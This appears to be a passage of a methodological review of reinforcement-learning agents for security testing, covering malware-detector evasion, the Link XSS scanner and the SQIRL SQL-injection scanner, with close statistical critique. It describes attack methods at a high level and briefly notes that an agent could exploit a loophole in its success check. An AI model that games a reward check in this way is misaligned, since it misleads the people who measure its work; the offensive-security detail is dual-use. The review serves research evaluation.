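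Under these conditions, the main thing left for an agent to learn is how to succeed quickly. The mean score barely reflects speed, because a successful episode ends just after the score crosses the threshold, whether that happens at step 10 or step 900. The evasion rate after 10, 50 and 100 edits would test the learned policy much better. The original study found that ten edits were often enough, which suggests these limits would not be too strict, though the re-run's detector could be harder to evade.

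### Whether the agents had enough training

A training budget of 50,000 steps could include as few as 50 complete episodes, because each one can last 1,000 steps. If half of the training episodes failed and ran to that limit, there would be at most 100 episodes. By comparison, the Android agent REPLICANT trained for 25,000 episodes, and several deep Q-learning agents that had 1,000 episodes did no better than random choice.

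The re-run trained its agent with proximal policy optimisation, which collected 1,024 steps before each round of updates, so the training budget allowed only about 49 rounds. When an episode ran to its limit, nearly all the data for a round came from a single malware report, which makes it hard to learn a rule that works across reports. The budget was within the range that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used, so their agents may have had the same problem.

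McFadden and colleagues show no learning curve for these agents, although they recommend one in their own review. They also report only one learning rate, 0.003. This is ten times the rate in their network-defence experiments, where changing the rate greatly affected the result. A longer training run or a different learning rate might therefore have increased the agents' lead.

The random baseline needs no training, so undertraining would not weaken it. The finding that the action set is powerful by itself is therefore fairly secure for this detector. The finding about learning is weaker, because the agents trained for 50,000 steps and the experiment can't show how much they could have gained from a million.

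The same distinction applies to full access. An optimal agent can't do worse with more information, since it can ignore whatever it doesn't need. If full access brought no improvement, the likely causes are limited training, unsuitable settings or a poor description of the report. A list of 768 numbers is a lot for a network to learn to use in 50 to 100 episodes.

The experiment compares two degrees of access to the detector, but even agents with full access lacked relevant information. The bonus for evasion depends on the step number, which is not part of the state. An agent that receives the same 768 numbers at steps 10 and 500 can't distinguish the two cases, although evasion is worth 10 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The language model also processes at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the environment splits longer reports into chunks and averages their numbers.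 In a report with 40 chunks, an edit to one chunk moves the average by only a fortieth of that chunk's change.

The number of runs is a strength of the experiment, but the right confidence interval depends on how the results vary. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between episodes within a run, the standard error of an agent's mean score is

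$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{20} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{400}}.$$

With invented values of 0.1 and 0.3, this is 0.027. Treating all 400 episodes as independent would give 0.016, which is too small because episodes from the same run share a policy. The random policy does not vary between runs, so its 400 episodes can count as independent if they use different reports. McFadden and colleagues do not say which calculation they used. If they pooled the episodes, the plotted intervals for the trained agents are too narrow.

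### The case against gradient-based attacks

McFadden and colleagues use malware evasion to illustrate a theoretical reason for choosing reinforcement learning over gradient-based attacks. Gradient-based attacks usually assume an input of fixed size, but a behaviour report may contain ten tokens or hundreds of thousands, and the attacker can keep adding to it, so a fixed input covers only a small part of what is possible. These attacks also work in feature space, so the attacker still has to find a program that matches the modified features. An agent avoids this step because it chooses only among permitted edits. McFadden and colleagues add that a converged agent can provide the probabilistic estimate of robustness described above.

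Tsingenopoulos and colleagues make a similar argument about adversarial training. A gradient-based method may use computation to generate reports that no program could produce. Correcting such a report takes more computation, and the corrected version often no longer lies in the direction of the gradient. Training on impossible reports may therefore do little to help the detector recognise real attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on one kind of alteration made a model more vulnerable to others.

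The results fit this argument, since gradient-based training barely reduced the attack success rate with 1,000 edits. But the comparison favours AutoRobust, because the test used the same kind of attack AutoRobust trained the detector against. It shows that defenders should train against the edits they expect to face, but not that a learned policy has to choose those edits.

Most of the argument against gradients supports simpler searches as much as it supports reinforcement learning. Random choice, MAB-Malware's bandit and GAMMA's genetic algorithm can all work with permitted edits, handle inputs of different lengths and do without gradients. They can also provide an upper limit on robustness, since any successful attack provides one. An agent gives a tighter limit only if it finds more successful attacks than they do.

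An attacker who knows the detector's parameters could also use gradients just to rank the permitted edits, then apply the best one and check the new score. This avoids having to turn a list of features back into a program. The original agent already used internal information in a similar way, through the explanation tool and the 32-number state, so it did not show that an attacker can succeed without access to the detector. The restricted agents in the re-run are better evidence on that point, although they too learned from the detector's scores during training.

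To show that adversarial training needs a learned policy, researchers would have to retrain one detector on the agent's reports and another on randomly edited ones, then attack both with newly trained agents and other methods. Neither team reports this comparison. Random editing takes less computation, and the re-run suggests it might produce useful training examples.

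## Link: searching for cross-site scripting

*Link* (Lee, Wi and Son, 2022) trained an agent to find reflected cross-site scripting, the variant in which a server sends a visitor's text straight back in its response. Unlike the original AutoRobust study, *Link* included a random baseline. It also tested the agent on real applications and on a benchmark not used in training.

Link is a black-box scanner, with access only to what an outside visitor can see. Lee and colleagues built it on Wapiti, an open-source scanner that sends each application a fixed list of attack inputs. Long lists waste requests. XSSer, another scanner, would send 1,292 useless inputs if only the last of its 1,293 worked. It can also happen that no input on a list works, because the right one depends on where the page displays the visitor's text and how the application filters it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced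 Wapiti's list with an agent. They also extended Wapiti's crawler, which follows links and collects places to enter text.

### How the agent builds an input

Link runs a separate episode for each entry point the crawler finds. It first sends up to four test strings and moves on if none comes back in the response. Otherwise, the agent has up to 500 attempts in training and 30 in testing. On each attempt, the agent chooses one of 39 actions, and Link sends the resulting text to the application.

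| Category | Actions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic input | 4 | Start with page code that carries a test script |
| Script component | 3 | Start with a bare script, for places where the page already expects code |
| Prefix | 14 | Separate the input from the page code before it |
| Suffix | 3 | Deal with the page code after it |
| Tag | 3 | Change the page element that carries the script |
| Attribute | 1 | Change a property of that element |
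| Script | 5 | Rewrite the test script |
| Whole string | 6 | Re-encode the input or substitute characters |

Link combines actions from different categories, but a new action replaces an earlier one from the same category. If an action doesn't apply to the current input, Link resends the same text and wastes the attempt.

The state has 47 features. Of these, 29 describe the current input, for example whether it contains a script or a quotation mark. Another 11 describe the page, mainly where the visitor's text appears. Three compare the text Link sent with the text that came back, three record the last two actions and how often the agent has used this input, and one records success.

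### Reward and training

The reward at step $t$, counting from zero, is

$$r_t = (500 - t)\,[\text{success}] - [a_t = a_{t-1}] - [x_t = x_{t-1}] - f_t.$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The input is $x_t$, and $f_t$ is the number of times the agent has already used it in the episode, divided by 500. The agent therefore loses a point for repeating an action and another for sending the same input twice in a row.

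Lee and colleagues designed the first term to encourage quick success, but most of the incentive comes from the discount factor of 0.95. Success at step 10 earns 490 and success at step 20 earns 480, only 2% less. After discounting to the start of the episode, the later success is worth 41% less.

The agent learns by advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates the advantage of an action as

$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

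Suppose the critic values the current state at 300 and the next one at 350, and the action brings no reward. The estimate is $0.95 \times 350 - 300 = 32.5$, so the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar states.

Training took 3.5 million steps and 39.5 hours on a desktop computer. A2C's reward levelled off near the end, which is evidence of convergence. Lee and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation, which reached almost the same reward more slowly, and deep Q-learning, whose reward did not rise steadily. McFadden and colleagues cite the paper's appendix as an example of how to specify an environment.

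The paper describes only one training run with the final settings. Lee and colleagues tested the agent five times and reported medians, because the policy chooses its actions partly by chance. Those five tests do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

### How Link decides that an input worked

Link parses the response into elements and scripts, as a browser would, and checks whether the test script is somewhere a browser would run it, but it doesn't run the page. Lee and colleagues tried a real browser but dropped it because training and testing took 20% longer, and Link had to parse the page anyway to compute the state. That seems a small saving for giving up direct evidence that the script runs. A site's security settings, for example, can stop a browser from running a script that is present in the page.

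The same check supplies the reward during training and counts the flaws found in the tests. If the check had a loophole, the agent could learn to exploit it, and the tests would count the result as a flaw. Random choice would benefit less, so the agent's lead over random choice would look larger than it was. The more recent *RECEIPT* (2026) is about verification that resists such reward hacking by agents searching for cross-site scripting.

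There is no sign that this happened with Link. It reported no false positives on the benchmarks, although that test was easy because Lee and colleagues had kept only applications with at least one flaw. The real applications were a better test, and Link again reported no false positives. ZAP, an open-source scanner, reported 19, including 18 in one application with no known flaws, and the commercial scanner Burp Suite reported three.

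### Benchmarks used in training and a held-out one

Link found 343 of the 376 flaws in four benchmarks, and random choice among the same actions found 232. However, Link had trained on three of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Flaws | Link | Random choice | Burp Suite | ZAP | Wapiti | Black Widow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing Range | 45 | 45 | 20 | 38 | 43 | 37 | 23 |
| WAVSEP | 60 | 60 | 28 | 54 | 52 | 30 | 13 |
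| Filter Evasion | 25 | 25 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 17 | 12 |
| *The three used in training* | *130* | *130* | *54* | *114* | *101* | *84* | *48* |
| OWASP (held out) | 246 | 213 | 178 | 186 | 186 | 137 | 157 |
| **Total** | **376** | **343** | **232** | **300** | **287** | **221** | **205** |

On the training benchmarks, Link found all 130 flaws and random choice found 54, a gain of 58 percentage points. On the OWASP benchmark, Link found 213 of 246 and random choice found 178, a gain of 14 points. Of the 111 extra flaws that Lee and colleagues credit to the agent, 76 were therefore in applications it had been trained on. The 3.5 million training steps come to about 27,000 attempts per application if spread evenly, so the agent could have memorised a good deal.

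The choice of actions also contributed to the perfect score on the training benchmarks. Lee and colleagues studied the known exploits for Firing Range and WAVSEP, along with published collections of filter-evasion techniques, and defined actions that could be combined to reproduce every one. They then wrote the 25 Filter Evasion applications, drawing partly on the same collections. The agent could therefore reach a solution in every case. This biases the comparison with the other scanners, whose developers had not fitted their inputs to these tests, but not the comparison with the random policy, which had the same advantage.

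Lee and colleagues disclosed in their conference slides that OWASP was outside the training set. But they left random choice out of the results and compared Link only with other scanners.

### Why the held-out gain is smaller

The 33 flaws that Link missed are not evidence that the agent had overfitted, despite the fall from 58 points to 14. In all 33 cases, scripts in the page built the request, and the crawler never found the place to enter text because it reads only the page's HTML. The agent succeeded against every flaw it could attack, but it had no chance to attack these 33, which the other scanners also missed.

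The gain was smaller on OWASP because random choice already found 84% of the 213 reachable flaws there, compared with 42% of those in the training benchmarks. The difference is probably due to how many actions a flaw requires. If exactly one of the 39 actions works, a random policy has a 54% chance of choosing it at least once in 30 attempts. The chance falls to 18% if the flaw needs two particular actions in the right order and no other action undoes them, and to 4% if it needs three. Random choice would succeed about 84% of the time if two or three of the 39 actions each worked alone. Many OWASP flaws are probably that easy, while the Filter Evasion applications, where random choice found 6 of 25, were built to require more elaborate inputs.

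The agent seems to have learned something that transfers to new applications, but the OWASP benchmark was too easy to show how much. Lee and colleagues could have measured this better by training without the Filter Evasion applications, which are harder, and testing on them.

The held-out gain probably isn't due to chance in which flaws the benchmark contains. Link found 35 flaws that the random policy missed, and the random policy found none that Link missed, because both used the same crawler and Link found every flaw the crawler could reach. Assuming the test cases are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 10 to 19 points, though this describes only one trained agent.

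Random choice might also have caught up if given more attempts. Lee and colleagues ran five test campaigns with the random policy, which together made 150 attempts per entry point, but they report only the median, not the number of flaws that at least one campaign found. For a flaw that needs two particular actions, the chance of finding it would rise from 18% in one campaign to 63% in five. Five random campaigns on OWASP would send about 82,000 requests, fewer than the 121,000 that Burp Suite sent in its single campaign.

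### What the agent may have learned

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to how the agent adapts its input to the page. In their example, an application neutralises special characters. The agent sent a basic input, then chose a change to the whole string, which worked. It needed five requests, including the initial test strings, while Burp Suite needed 13 and the other three scanners failed.

The agent may have correctly chosen this change based on the response, or it may just have learned that the change is a good one to try second. One of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that a learned order of actions matters a lot. They fixed one feature of the state at a time at its starting value and counted how many flaws the agent still found. The agent found 48% fewer when they fixed the feature that records its latest action, 12% fewer when they fixed the nearest special character before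 the visitor's text, and 9% fewer when they fixed the type of place where the text appears. An agent that mostly follows a learned order, with some adjustment to the page, would produce this pattern.

The experiment is only suggestive because Lee and colleagues did not retrain the agent after hiding a feature. A network trained with its last action as an input may fail without it, even if a network trained without that input could work. Several features describe the page and overlap in content, so hiding them one at a time also understates their combined value. A direct test would compare the agent with a policy that always tries the actions in the same good order regardless of the response, much like MAB-Malware's bandit in malware evasion.

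In *HAXSS*, Foley and Maffeis use separate agents to escape the surrounding page code and to get past the filter. This should shorten the sequence each agent has to learn.

### How much came from the rest of Link

A scanner that chose randomly among Link's actions and used Link's crawler and success check found 232 flaws, more than Wapiti or the academic scanner Black Widow. On the OWASP benchmark it found 178, only eight fewer than Burp Suite or ZAP. Most of Link's strength against the other scanners on held-out applications therefore comes from parts that don't involve learning.

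Link found 122 flaws that Wapiti missed, and Lee and colleagues traced the reasons. Wapiti missed 56 because it skipped the place to enter text, and 13 because its check failed to recognise a successful attack. It missed only the other 53 because of the inputs it sent. Choosing randomly among Link's actions might have found some of those too.

Lee and colleagues stress that Link needs few requests. It sent 13,423 on the four benchmarks, compared with 141,366 for Burp Suite and 36,587 for ZAP, though Wapiti and Black Widow sent fewer. Link used the fewest requests per flaw found, 39, compared with 42 for Wapiti and 89 for random choice. Part of the reduction relative to random choice follows automatically from finding more flaws, because a policy stops when it succeeds and otherwise uses all 30 attempts. *Automating XSS Vulnerability Testing Using Reinforcement Learning* (Hasegawa, Hidano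 and Fukushima, 2023) also reports a large reduction in requests as the main benefit of its agent.

Training took another 3.5 million attempts. Unlike MEME's training queries, these went to practice applications the researchers controlled, so the owner of a real site would never see them.

### Real applications

Lee and colleagues also tested the scanners on 12 real applications with 49 flaws between them, allowing each scanner three hours.

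| Scanner | Flaws found | False positives | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite | 46 | 3 | 38,622 |
| Link | 43 | 0 | 4,105 |
| ZAP | 36 | 19 | 147,595 |
| Wapiti | 33 | 0 | 7,175 |
| Black Widow | 25 | 0 | 879 |

Burp Suite found three more flaws than Link but sent nine times as many requests. Lee and colleagues attribute the extra findings to Burp Suite's better crawler, which can guess the names of unlinked pages. Link found every flaw that Burp Suite detected at the entry points Link's own crawler had found. The researchers could not give Link the same crawler because Burp Suite's source code is not public. *Grey-Box Fuzzing Based on Reinforcement Learning for XSS Vulnerabilities* addresses the problem of missed entry points by analysing the application's code and configuration files, which requires access to both.

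This is good evidence that Link as a whole works on applications it did not train on. It provides little evidence about the learned policy, because there is no random baseline for the real applications. Link found ten more flaws than Wapiti, but five of those were in a single application where Wapiti found nothing. Wapiti may have skipped the relevant entry points there, as it often did on the benchmarks. The applications were also known to be vulnerable, and some came from advisories published by the maker of another scanner, which favours flaws that automated tools can find.

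A separate test on recent software versions found four previously unknown flaws, three in one application and one in another. Nobody could have designed the actions around those flaws, so this is the study's cleanest held-out result, though a small one.

Burp Suite found more of the known flaws overall than Link did, and Link did not find more than the best of its rivals in any application. A later survey, *Machine Learning for Detection and Mitigation of Web Vulnerabilities and Web Attacks* (2023), overstates Link's result by reporting that none of the other scanners could find the 43 flaws. The confusion may come from 12 flaws, apparently in the benchmarks, that Lee and colleagues say only Link found.

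### The re-run and its merged states

McFadden and colleagues retrained Link to test the effect of its state. They objected that some of the 47 features combine things the agent needs to distinguish. For example, one feature records that the input contains a media element but not which of four kinds. The environment picks the kind at random when the agent chooses the action that creates the element. An application may block one kind and let another through, but the agent receives the same description of its input in both cases. The agent also loses a point for repeating the action, although a second try might produce a kind that works.

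In the review's terms, this is both a modelling error and unnecessary partial observability. McFadden and colleagues split the merged features, increasing the total from 47 to 53, and trained 20 agents on WAVSEP with each feature set.

| State | Flaws found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 47 features | 75.2% | 59.4% to 90.9% |
| Separated, 53 features | 85.3% | 76.7% to 94.0% |

The Link paper describes the 10.1-point increase as a significant improvement. That claim depends on the difference between the averages, but the paper gives an interval only for each average, not for the difference.

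### Comparing two averages from their intervals

A reader can work out an approximate interval for the difference from the published figures. The half-widths of the two intervals are $h_1 = 15.75$ and $h_2 = 8.65$ points. With 20 runs, each half-width is 2.09 standard errors, so the standard errors are 7.5 and 4.1. If the runs are independent, the squares of the standard errors add up:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{7.5^2 + 4.1^2} \approx 8.6$$

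The multiplier for the difference is about 2.04, slightly below 2.09 because both sets of runs contribute information. The interval is then

$$10.1 \pm 2.04 \times 8.6 \approx 10.1 \pm 17.5,$$

or about −7 to 28 points. Zero is well inside it. If the two versions were equally good on average, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one experiment in four. The data therefore don't establish the improvement.

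A quicker version of the method combines the half-widths directly, without calculating standard errors. This gives $\sqrt{15.75^2 + 8.65^2} = 18.0$, nearly the same answer. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is even quicker but can mislead, because it amounts to adding the half-widths. For example, averages of 50 and 65, each with a half-width of 10, have overlapping intervals, but the half-width of their difference is only about 14, so the difference of 15 is statistically significant.

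Separating the features may still help. The best estimate is a gain of 10 points, or about three flaws out of 32, and there is a plausible reason to expect a gain, but the true figure could be zero or twice as large. To detect a true difference of 10 points with 80% power, McFadden and colleagues would have needed about 115 runs of each version. At 39.5 hours per run, as in the original study, all the runs would take about a year on one desktop machine.

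They also point out that the lower end of the interval rose by 17.3 points and call this an improvement in lower-bound performance. But the lower end is a low estimate of the average, not the score of a bad run. It rose partly because the average rose and partly because the interval narrowed.

The spread between runs may be the more interesting result. Multiplying the standard errors by $\sqrt{20}$ gives a standard deviation of about 34 points with the original state and 18 with the separated one. The first is very large for a percentage that averages 75, and could arise, for instance, if 16 agents found 92% of the flaws and four found only 8%. In that case, the merged features might mainly make some training runs fail, rather than make every agent a little worse. The difference in spread would be significant under a standard test, but that test assumes normally distributed results and becomes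 unreliable when a few runs fail badly. A plot of all 40 results would help to settle this.

### Why 75.2% does not contradict 60 out of 60

The original agent found all 60 flaws in WAVSEP, and the retrained agents with the same state found 75.2% on average. It is tempting to conclude that the original result was a lucky run or that it failed to replicate. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

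- Lee and colleagues trained their agent on three benchmarks with 130 vulnerable applications, and McFadden and colleagues used only WAVSEP. Practice on the other two may have helped.
- Lee and colleagues counted 60 flaws in WAVSEP, while McFadden and colleagues counted 32. If the smaller set contains a larger share of hard cases, the same agent would score lower on it.
- The original figure is the median of five tests of one agent, and the new one is an average over 20 agents.
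- The rewards differ slightly. As McFadden and colleagues describe their version, the agent loses a point at every step, and not only when it repeats itself.

Even without these differences, both results could be correct. In the invented example above, four out of five training runs produce a good agent, so a team that trains only one will probably get a good one. Its score would fairly describe that agent, but anyone planning to train their own couldn't tell from it that one run in five fails.

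The re-run also has no random baseline. In the original study, random choice found 28 of the 60 WAVSEP flaws (47%), but the re-run cannot be compared directly with that figure either, because the flaw counts differ. A new baseline would have shown whether the worst of the 20 agents had learned anything.

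## SQIRL: searching for SQL injection

Lee and colleagues compared Link with random choice on benchmarks but not on real applications. In *SQIRL*, Al Wahaibi, Foley and Maffeis (2023) compared their own agent with random choice on both. The agent uses the database's logs to search for SQL injection. It found 33 flaws in production applications, and random choice among the same actions found 32 of them.

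### An earlier simulation

Erdődi, Sommervoll and Zennaro (2021) had already trained agents on a much simpler version of the task in *Simulating SQL Injection Vulnerability Exploitation Using Q-Learning Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their simulated web page has one input field, does not filter input, and uses standard names for its database tables. The agent is given the general form of the solution and the fact that the field is vulnerable. It only has to find how the page's query encloses the visitor's text (three possibilities) and how many columns the query returns (one to five). Each episode starts with a new random query, so the agent has to learn a procedure that works for all of them.

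The agent chooses from 51 ready-made inputs. Six test how the query encloses the text, 30 probe the number of columns, and 15 attempt the injection. Exactly one of those 15 works in each episode. The agent earns 10 points for using that input and loses 1 point for using any other. The state lists the inputs tried so far and whether each returned any data.

After a million training episodes, ten agents that stored their estimates in a table needed about 4.8 inputs on average. Erdődi and colleagues compare this with 25.5 for trying all 51 inputs in random order. But 36 of those inputs can never complete the attack, and trying only the 15 injection attempts would take eight on average. A short script that first tests how the query encloses the text and then tries each number of columns would take about 4.7 if every number is equally likely, about as many as the agents needed. From rewards alone,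 the agents learned a good procedure that a person could have written in a few lines.

Agents with a neural network did about as well once Erdődi and colleagues changed one setting, the number of stored steps used in each update. With the default value, four of ten agents failed to learn a reliable policy. The median was six inputs but the mean was 214, probably because the failed agents got stuck in loops. A few failed runs like these could also explain the large spread in the re-run of Link.

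### How SQIRL builds an input

SQIRL works on real applications, where it has to find the vulnerable fields and get past filters. It needs permission to read the database's logs, which record the queries the application sends. Its crawler puts a unique marker in each field and looks for it in the logs. This reveals which fields reach the database, even if the page shows no result.

The agent then builds an input for each field piece by piece. After every request, the environment reads the logged query and decides what the agent should work on next:

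- If the query caused an error, or the text is still confined to its intended place, the agent tries to break out of that place.
- If the text has broken out, the agent tries to change what the query does by adding a harmless pause command.
- If the application has altered the text, the agent tries to rewrite it so that it passes the filter.

Each of these sub-tasks has its own actions. The guidance comes from the environment, so a random policy benefits from it too.

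SQIRL learns how to represent its inputs, whereas Link used hand-written features. It uses two autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a sequence into a fixed-length list of numbers and reconstruct the sequence from that list. One encodes the agent's input and the other encodes the resulting database query, each as 1,024 numbers. One more number indicates whether there was an error, so the state has 2,049 numbers. Al Wahaibi and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 100,000 generated examples.

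The number of possible actions grows with the input. The agent can add any of 27 pieces at any position, or remove a piece that is already there. For an input of $n$ pieces, this gives

$$27(n+1) + n = 28n + 27$$

actions: 27 for an empty input, 55 after one piece and 307 after ten. An ordinary deep Q-learning network has one output per action, so it can't handle a changing number. SQIRL's network takes the state together with a short description of one action and estimates the value of that action alone. The agent repeats this for every available action and picks the highest value.

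The agent loses 1 point for each unsuccessful request. To guide it before its first success, SQIRL adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It computes the bonus with two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is larger for states unlike those the agent has seen, and SQIRL uses this error as the bonus, up to 0.7 points. If SQIRL simply adds the bonus to the penalty, the agent still loses at least 0.3 points per unsuccessful request, so it can't gain points by exploring forever.

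During training, four workers attack the same practice flaw in parallel, in episodes of up to 30 requests. After every 20 episodes, SQIRL averages their network weights and sends the result to all four. It moves on to the next flaw when 14 of the last 20 episodes have succeeded, or after 200 episodes.

### Flaws found on the benchmark and in production

Al Wahaibi and colleagues built a benchmark of 30 vulnerable inputs, with a repaired copy of each to test for false positives. They also tested 14 production applications, ten picked at random from a public list and four with serious known injection flaws. One of the four was WordPress, which they tested with seven plugins. They gave every scanner all the input locations that SQIRL's crawler had found, so a better crawler can't explain SQIRL's lead, though it might explain Link's.

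The first column of the table gives the benchmark results without query results or error messages on the page. The second gives the results with this extra output, which helps some scanners. SQIRL and its random version don't use it.

| Tool | Benchmark flaws, no extra output (of 30) | Benchmark flaws, extra output (of 30) | Production flaws (of 33) | Requests per vulnerable input in production |
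|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIRL | 30 | – | 33 | 111 |
| Random choice | 22 | – | 32 | 475 |
| ZAP (advanced plugin on the benchmark) | 21 | 21 | 25 | 4,414 |
| Sqlmap | 17 | 17 | 22 | 2,281 |
| Burp Suite | 17 | 22 | 20 | 211 |
| Arachni | 0 | 30 | 20 | 720 |
| Wapiti | 0 | 21 | 6 | 30 |

On the benchmark, the trained agent found every flaw that random choice found, plus eight more. That result would be unlikely if the two policies were equally good. In production, the agent again found every flaw that random choice found, but only one more, which is no evidence that it tends to find more.

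The production flaws were apparently easier to find by chance, since random choice found 97% of them, compared with 73% of those on the benchmark. The 33 production flaws came from only four of the 14 applications, and 18 were in a single hotel-management system. Flaws by the same developers are likely to resemble each other, so these are less varied evidence than 33 unrelated flaws would be. The total includes only flaws that at least one tool found, and the number that every tool missed is unknown.

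Of the 33 flaws, 22 were previously unknown. This is good evidence that SQIRL is useful, since other people had already examined these applications for vulnerabilities. It is little evidence that the learned policy helps, because random choice missed only one flaw and so must have found at least 21 of the 22. The count also depends on how flaws are grouped, since the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the disclosed flaws under six entries.

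### What the policy saved

SQIRL makes up to ten attempts of 30 requests on each field, or 300 requests. On the benchmark it averaged 25 requests per vulnerable input, while random choice averaged 93. Most of that saving comes from the eight flaws that random choice missed. If each failure used all 300 requests, they account for about 2,400 of random choice's 2,790 requests. That leaves about 18 for each flaw that random choice found, so the agent can't have saved more than about 17 requests on each of these, on average.

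The production result is more convincing. Random choice missed only one flaw there, but it needed four times as many requests as the trained agent. (Its average of 475 requests is above the limit for one field, presumably because some forms have several.) The policy's main contribution in production was therefore to find a working input in fewer requests. The agent still took longer, averaging 159 seconds against 133 for random choice, probably because it estimates a value for hundreds of possible actions before each request.

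However, these figures cover only vulnerable inputs. On the benchmark's repaired inputs, both policies used all 300 requests every time. Suppose an application has 100 input fields, five of them vulnerable, and each of the others takes 300 requests. At the production averages, the agent would send about 29,100 requests and random choice about 30,900, a saving of only 6%. The learned policy would save many more requests if it could detect that a field is not vulnerable and stop early. Wapiti stopped after about 35 requests on repaired inputs.

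Al Wahaibi and colleagues also credit learning with the variety of SQIRL's inputs. They sorted the inputs by structure and counted ten types for SQIRL, more than for any other scanner. Many were unlike those in published lists. But they compared SQIRL's inputs only with those from other tools and lists, not with those from the random version. Choosing randomly among the same actions would probably produce a lot of variety too, since the variety comes from being able to add any piece anywhere.

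### What the other scanners could not see

In production, SQIRL found seven more flaws than ZAP, the best of the other scanners, even when it chose actions at random. The trained agent found one more than that. Most of SQIRL's advantage in finding flaws therefore comes from parts that don't involve learning, mainly its access to the logs and its set of actions.

The logs show which fields reach the database, how the application changed the agent's text, and whether an attack succeeded. The other scanners have to infer all this from web pages. Al Wahaibi and colleagues say they chose scanners needing similar access to the application, but none of the others read the logs. Access to information made a large difference in the benchmark, where Arachni found all 30 flaws when the page displayed error messages and none when it didn't.

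Letting the scanners use error messages was a reasonable attempt to make the benchmark comparison fairer, but it didn't give them the same information as SQIRL, and the production applications didn't provide those messages. A better test would run each scanner's own inputs and check the logs for success. If Wapiti's 35 inputs did much better under that check, SQIRL's advantage would come largely from the logs. Otherwise, SQIRL's actions would explain more of its advantage.

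Al Wahaibi and colleagues defend their grey-box design by arguing that developers and authorised testers can access the logs, while outside attackers usually can't. That is a good reason to build the tool this way, but the comparison with the scanners still doesn't test reinforcement learning.

Confirming success through the logs also makes the count more reliable. Without the extra output, ZAP's standard plugin appeared to find 22 of the 30 benchmark flaws, the same number as random choice. But it also reported 22 of the 30 repaired inputs as vulnerable, and a manual check showed that it had not actually found any of the 22 flaws. SQIRL and its random version reported no false positives in either evaluation.

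SQIRL's check looks for certain patterns in the logged query and does not observe what the database does. In the notes accompanying their code, Al Wahaibi and colleagues warn that newer versions of MySQL, a widely used database system, also log malformed queries, which can lead SQIRL to report false positives. They recommend testing with version 5. Repeating the experiment on a newer version could therefore produce a higher score even if the agent is no better.

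### Which parts of the agent helped

Al Wahaibi and colleagues started with the random version and added one part of the design at a time. They trained each version on the benchmark and then tested it on all 30 flaws.

| Version | Flaws found | Requests per vulnerable input | Seconds per vulnerable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22 | 91.9 | 5.7 |
| Deep Q-learning with a simple encoding of the text | 25 | 65.8 | 191.7 |
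| With autoencoders | 26 | 50.1 | 26.8 |
| With the novelty bonus | 30 | 41.8 | 31.1 |
| With several workers (full SQIRL) | 30 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| Workers training on different flaws | 29 | 33.0 | 29.7 |

The novelty bonus seems to have helped most with finding flaws. It added four of the eight that SQIRL found beyond those found by random choice. The autoencoders added one, but they cut the time per input by 86%. The workers reduced the number of requests by another 43%. They may also have given the agent more experience of each flaw, so the gain is not necessarily due to averaging their networks.

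The paper gives one result per version and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. That variation matters because the differences between versions are small. In the 2026 re-run of SQIRL by McFadden and colleagues, the published intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of about 7 percentage points on easy flaws and 15 on harder ones, or between two and five flaws on a benchmark of 30. The steady rise in the table makes it likely that the design as a whole helps, but the gain from any one version to the next could be due to chance.

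### Testing on flaws from the training set

Al Wahaibi and colleagues trained the agent on 20 of the 30 benchmark flaws and held back the ten hardest. The headline result of 30 out of 30 therefore includes the 20 flaws used for training.

Al Wahaibi and colleagues defend testing the agent on its training examples as standard practice in reinforcement learning, where success in training is already evidence that the agent can do its task. They add that the agent never sees labels for the examples, only changes in what it observes. They contrast this with supervised learning, where training leaks information about the labels, so testing on the same examples would be wrong.

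The first argument holds for a game but not for a scanner. An agent that learns to win at chess by playing chess has done what its designers wanted. A scanner has to find flaws in applications it didn't practice on, and success on 20 practice flaws whose solutions the researchers already know is weak evidence that it can.

The second argument is incomplete because it leaves out the reward. The agent learns from the reward which inputs worked, and this is more useful than a "vulnerable" label, which it doesn't receive. It can send up to 6,000 requests per worker on each practice flaw. The state includes the database query, which differs from flaw to flaw, so a large network could store one solution for each query. There's no proof that SQIRL did this, but a test on the practice flaws can't rule it out.

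The argument for generalisation can be made without those 20 flaws. SQIRL found all 43 flaws that were new to it, ten held-out benchmark flaws and 33 in production. The paper doesn't list the eight benchmark flaws that random choice missed, so random choice found between 34 of the 43, if all eight were held out, and 42, if none were. SQIRL therefore found between one and nine more of these flaws than random choice did.

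The ten held-out flaws also partly overlap with the training set. Five reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, and one of these has the same database query as a training flaw, though its filter may differ. The other five were written for the benchmark, and four of them combine a filter from the training set with a different query. Only one has a filter that the agent had not seen in training. Success on these flaws shows that the agent can apply familiar techniques in new settings, which is useful in testing, but it is little evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar filters.

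### Learning during the test

The agent also keeps learning during the test, though Al Wahaibi and colleagues halve the learning rate and lower the share of random actions to 10%. Erdődi and colleagues also keep their table-based agents learning at test time, arguing that a deployed agent should be able to adapt if its surroundings change.

Training on the targets is a legitimate way to run a scanner, and SQIRL counts every request it makes in the process. But the score then measures a system that is still learning, not the fixed policy that training produced. The agent can learn from its first few attempts on a field how to succeed on later ones.

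SQIRL may also apply what it learns on one field to the next. The code saves an updated network at the end of a test run, which suggests that SQIRL does not reset the policy between fields. In the hotel-management system with 18 flaws, an input that worked once may have worked again with little change. Random choice makes no use of earlier results, so this could partly explain why the agent needed fewer requests.

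Two simple experiments would show how much the learned policy contributes to the production result. One is to freeze the policy before the test. The other is to let the random version remember which inputs worked on previous fields and try those first. If that version also needed about 111 requests, the production result would be evidence for reusing successful inputs, not for a learned policy.

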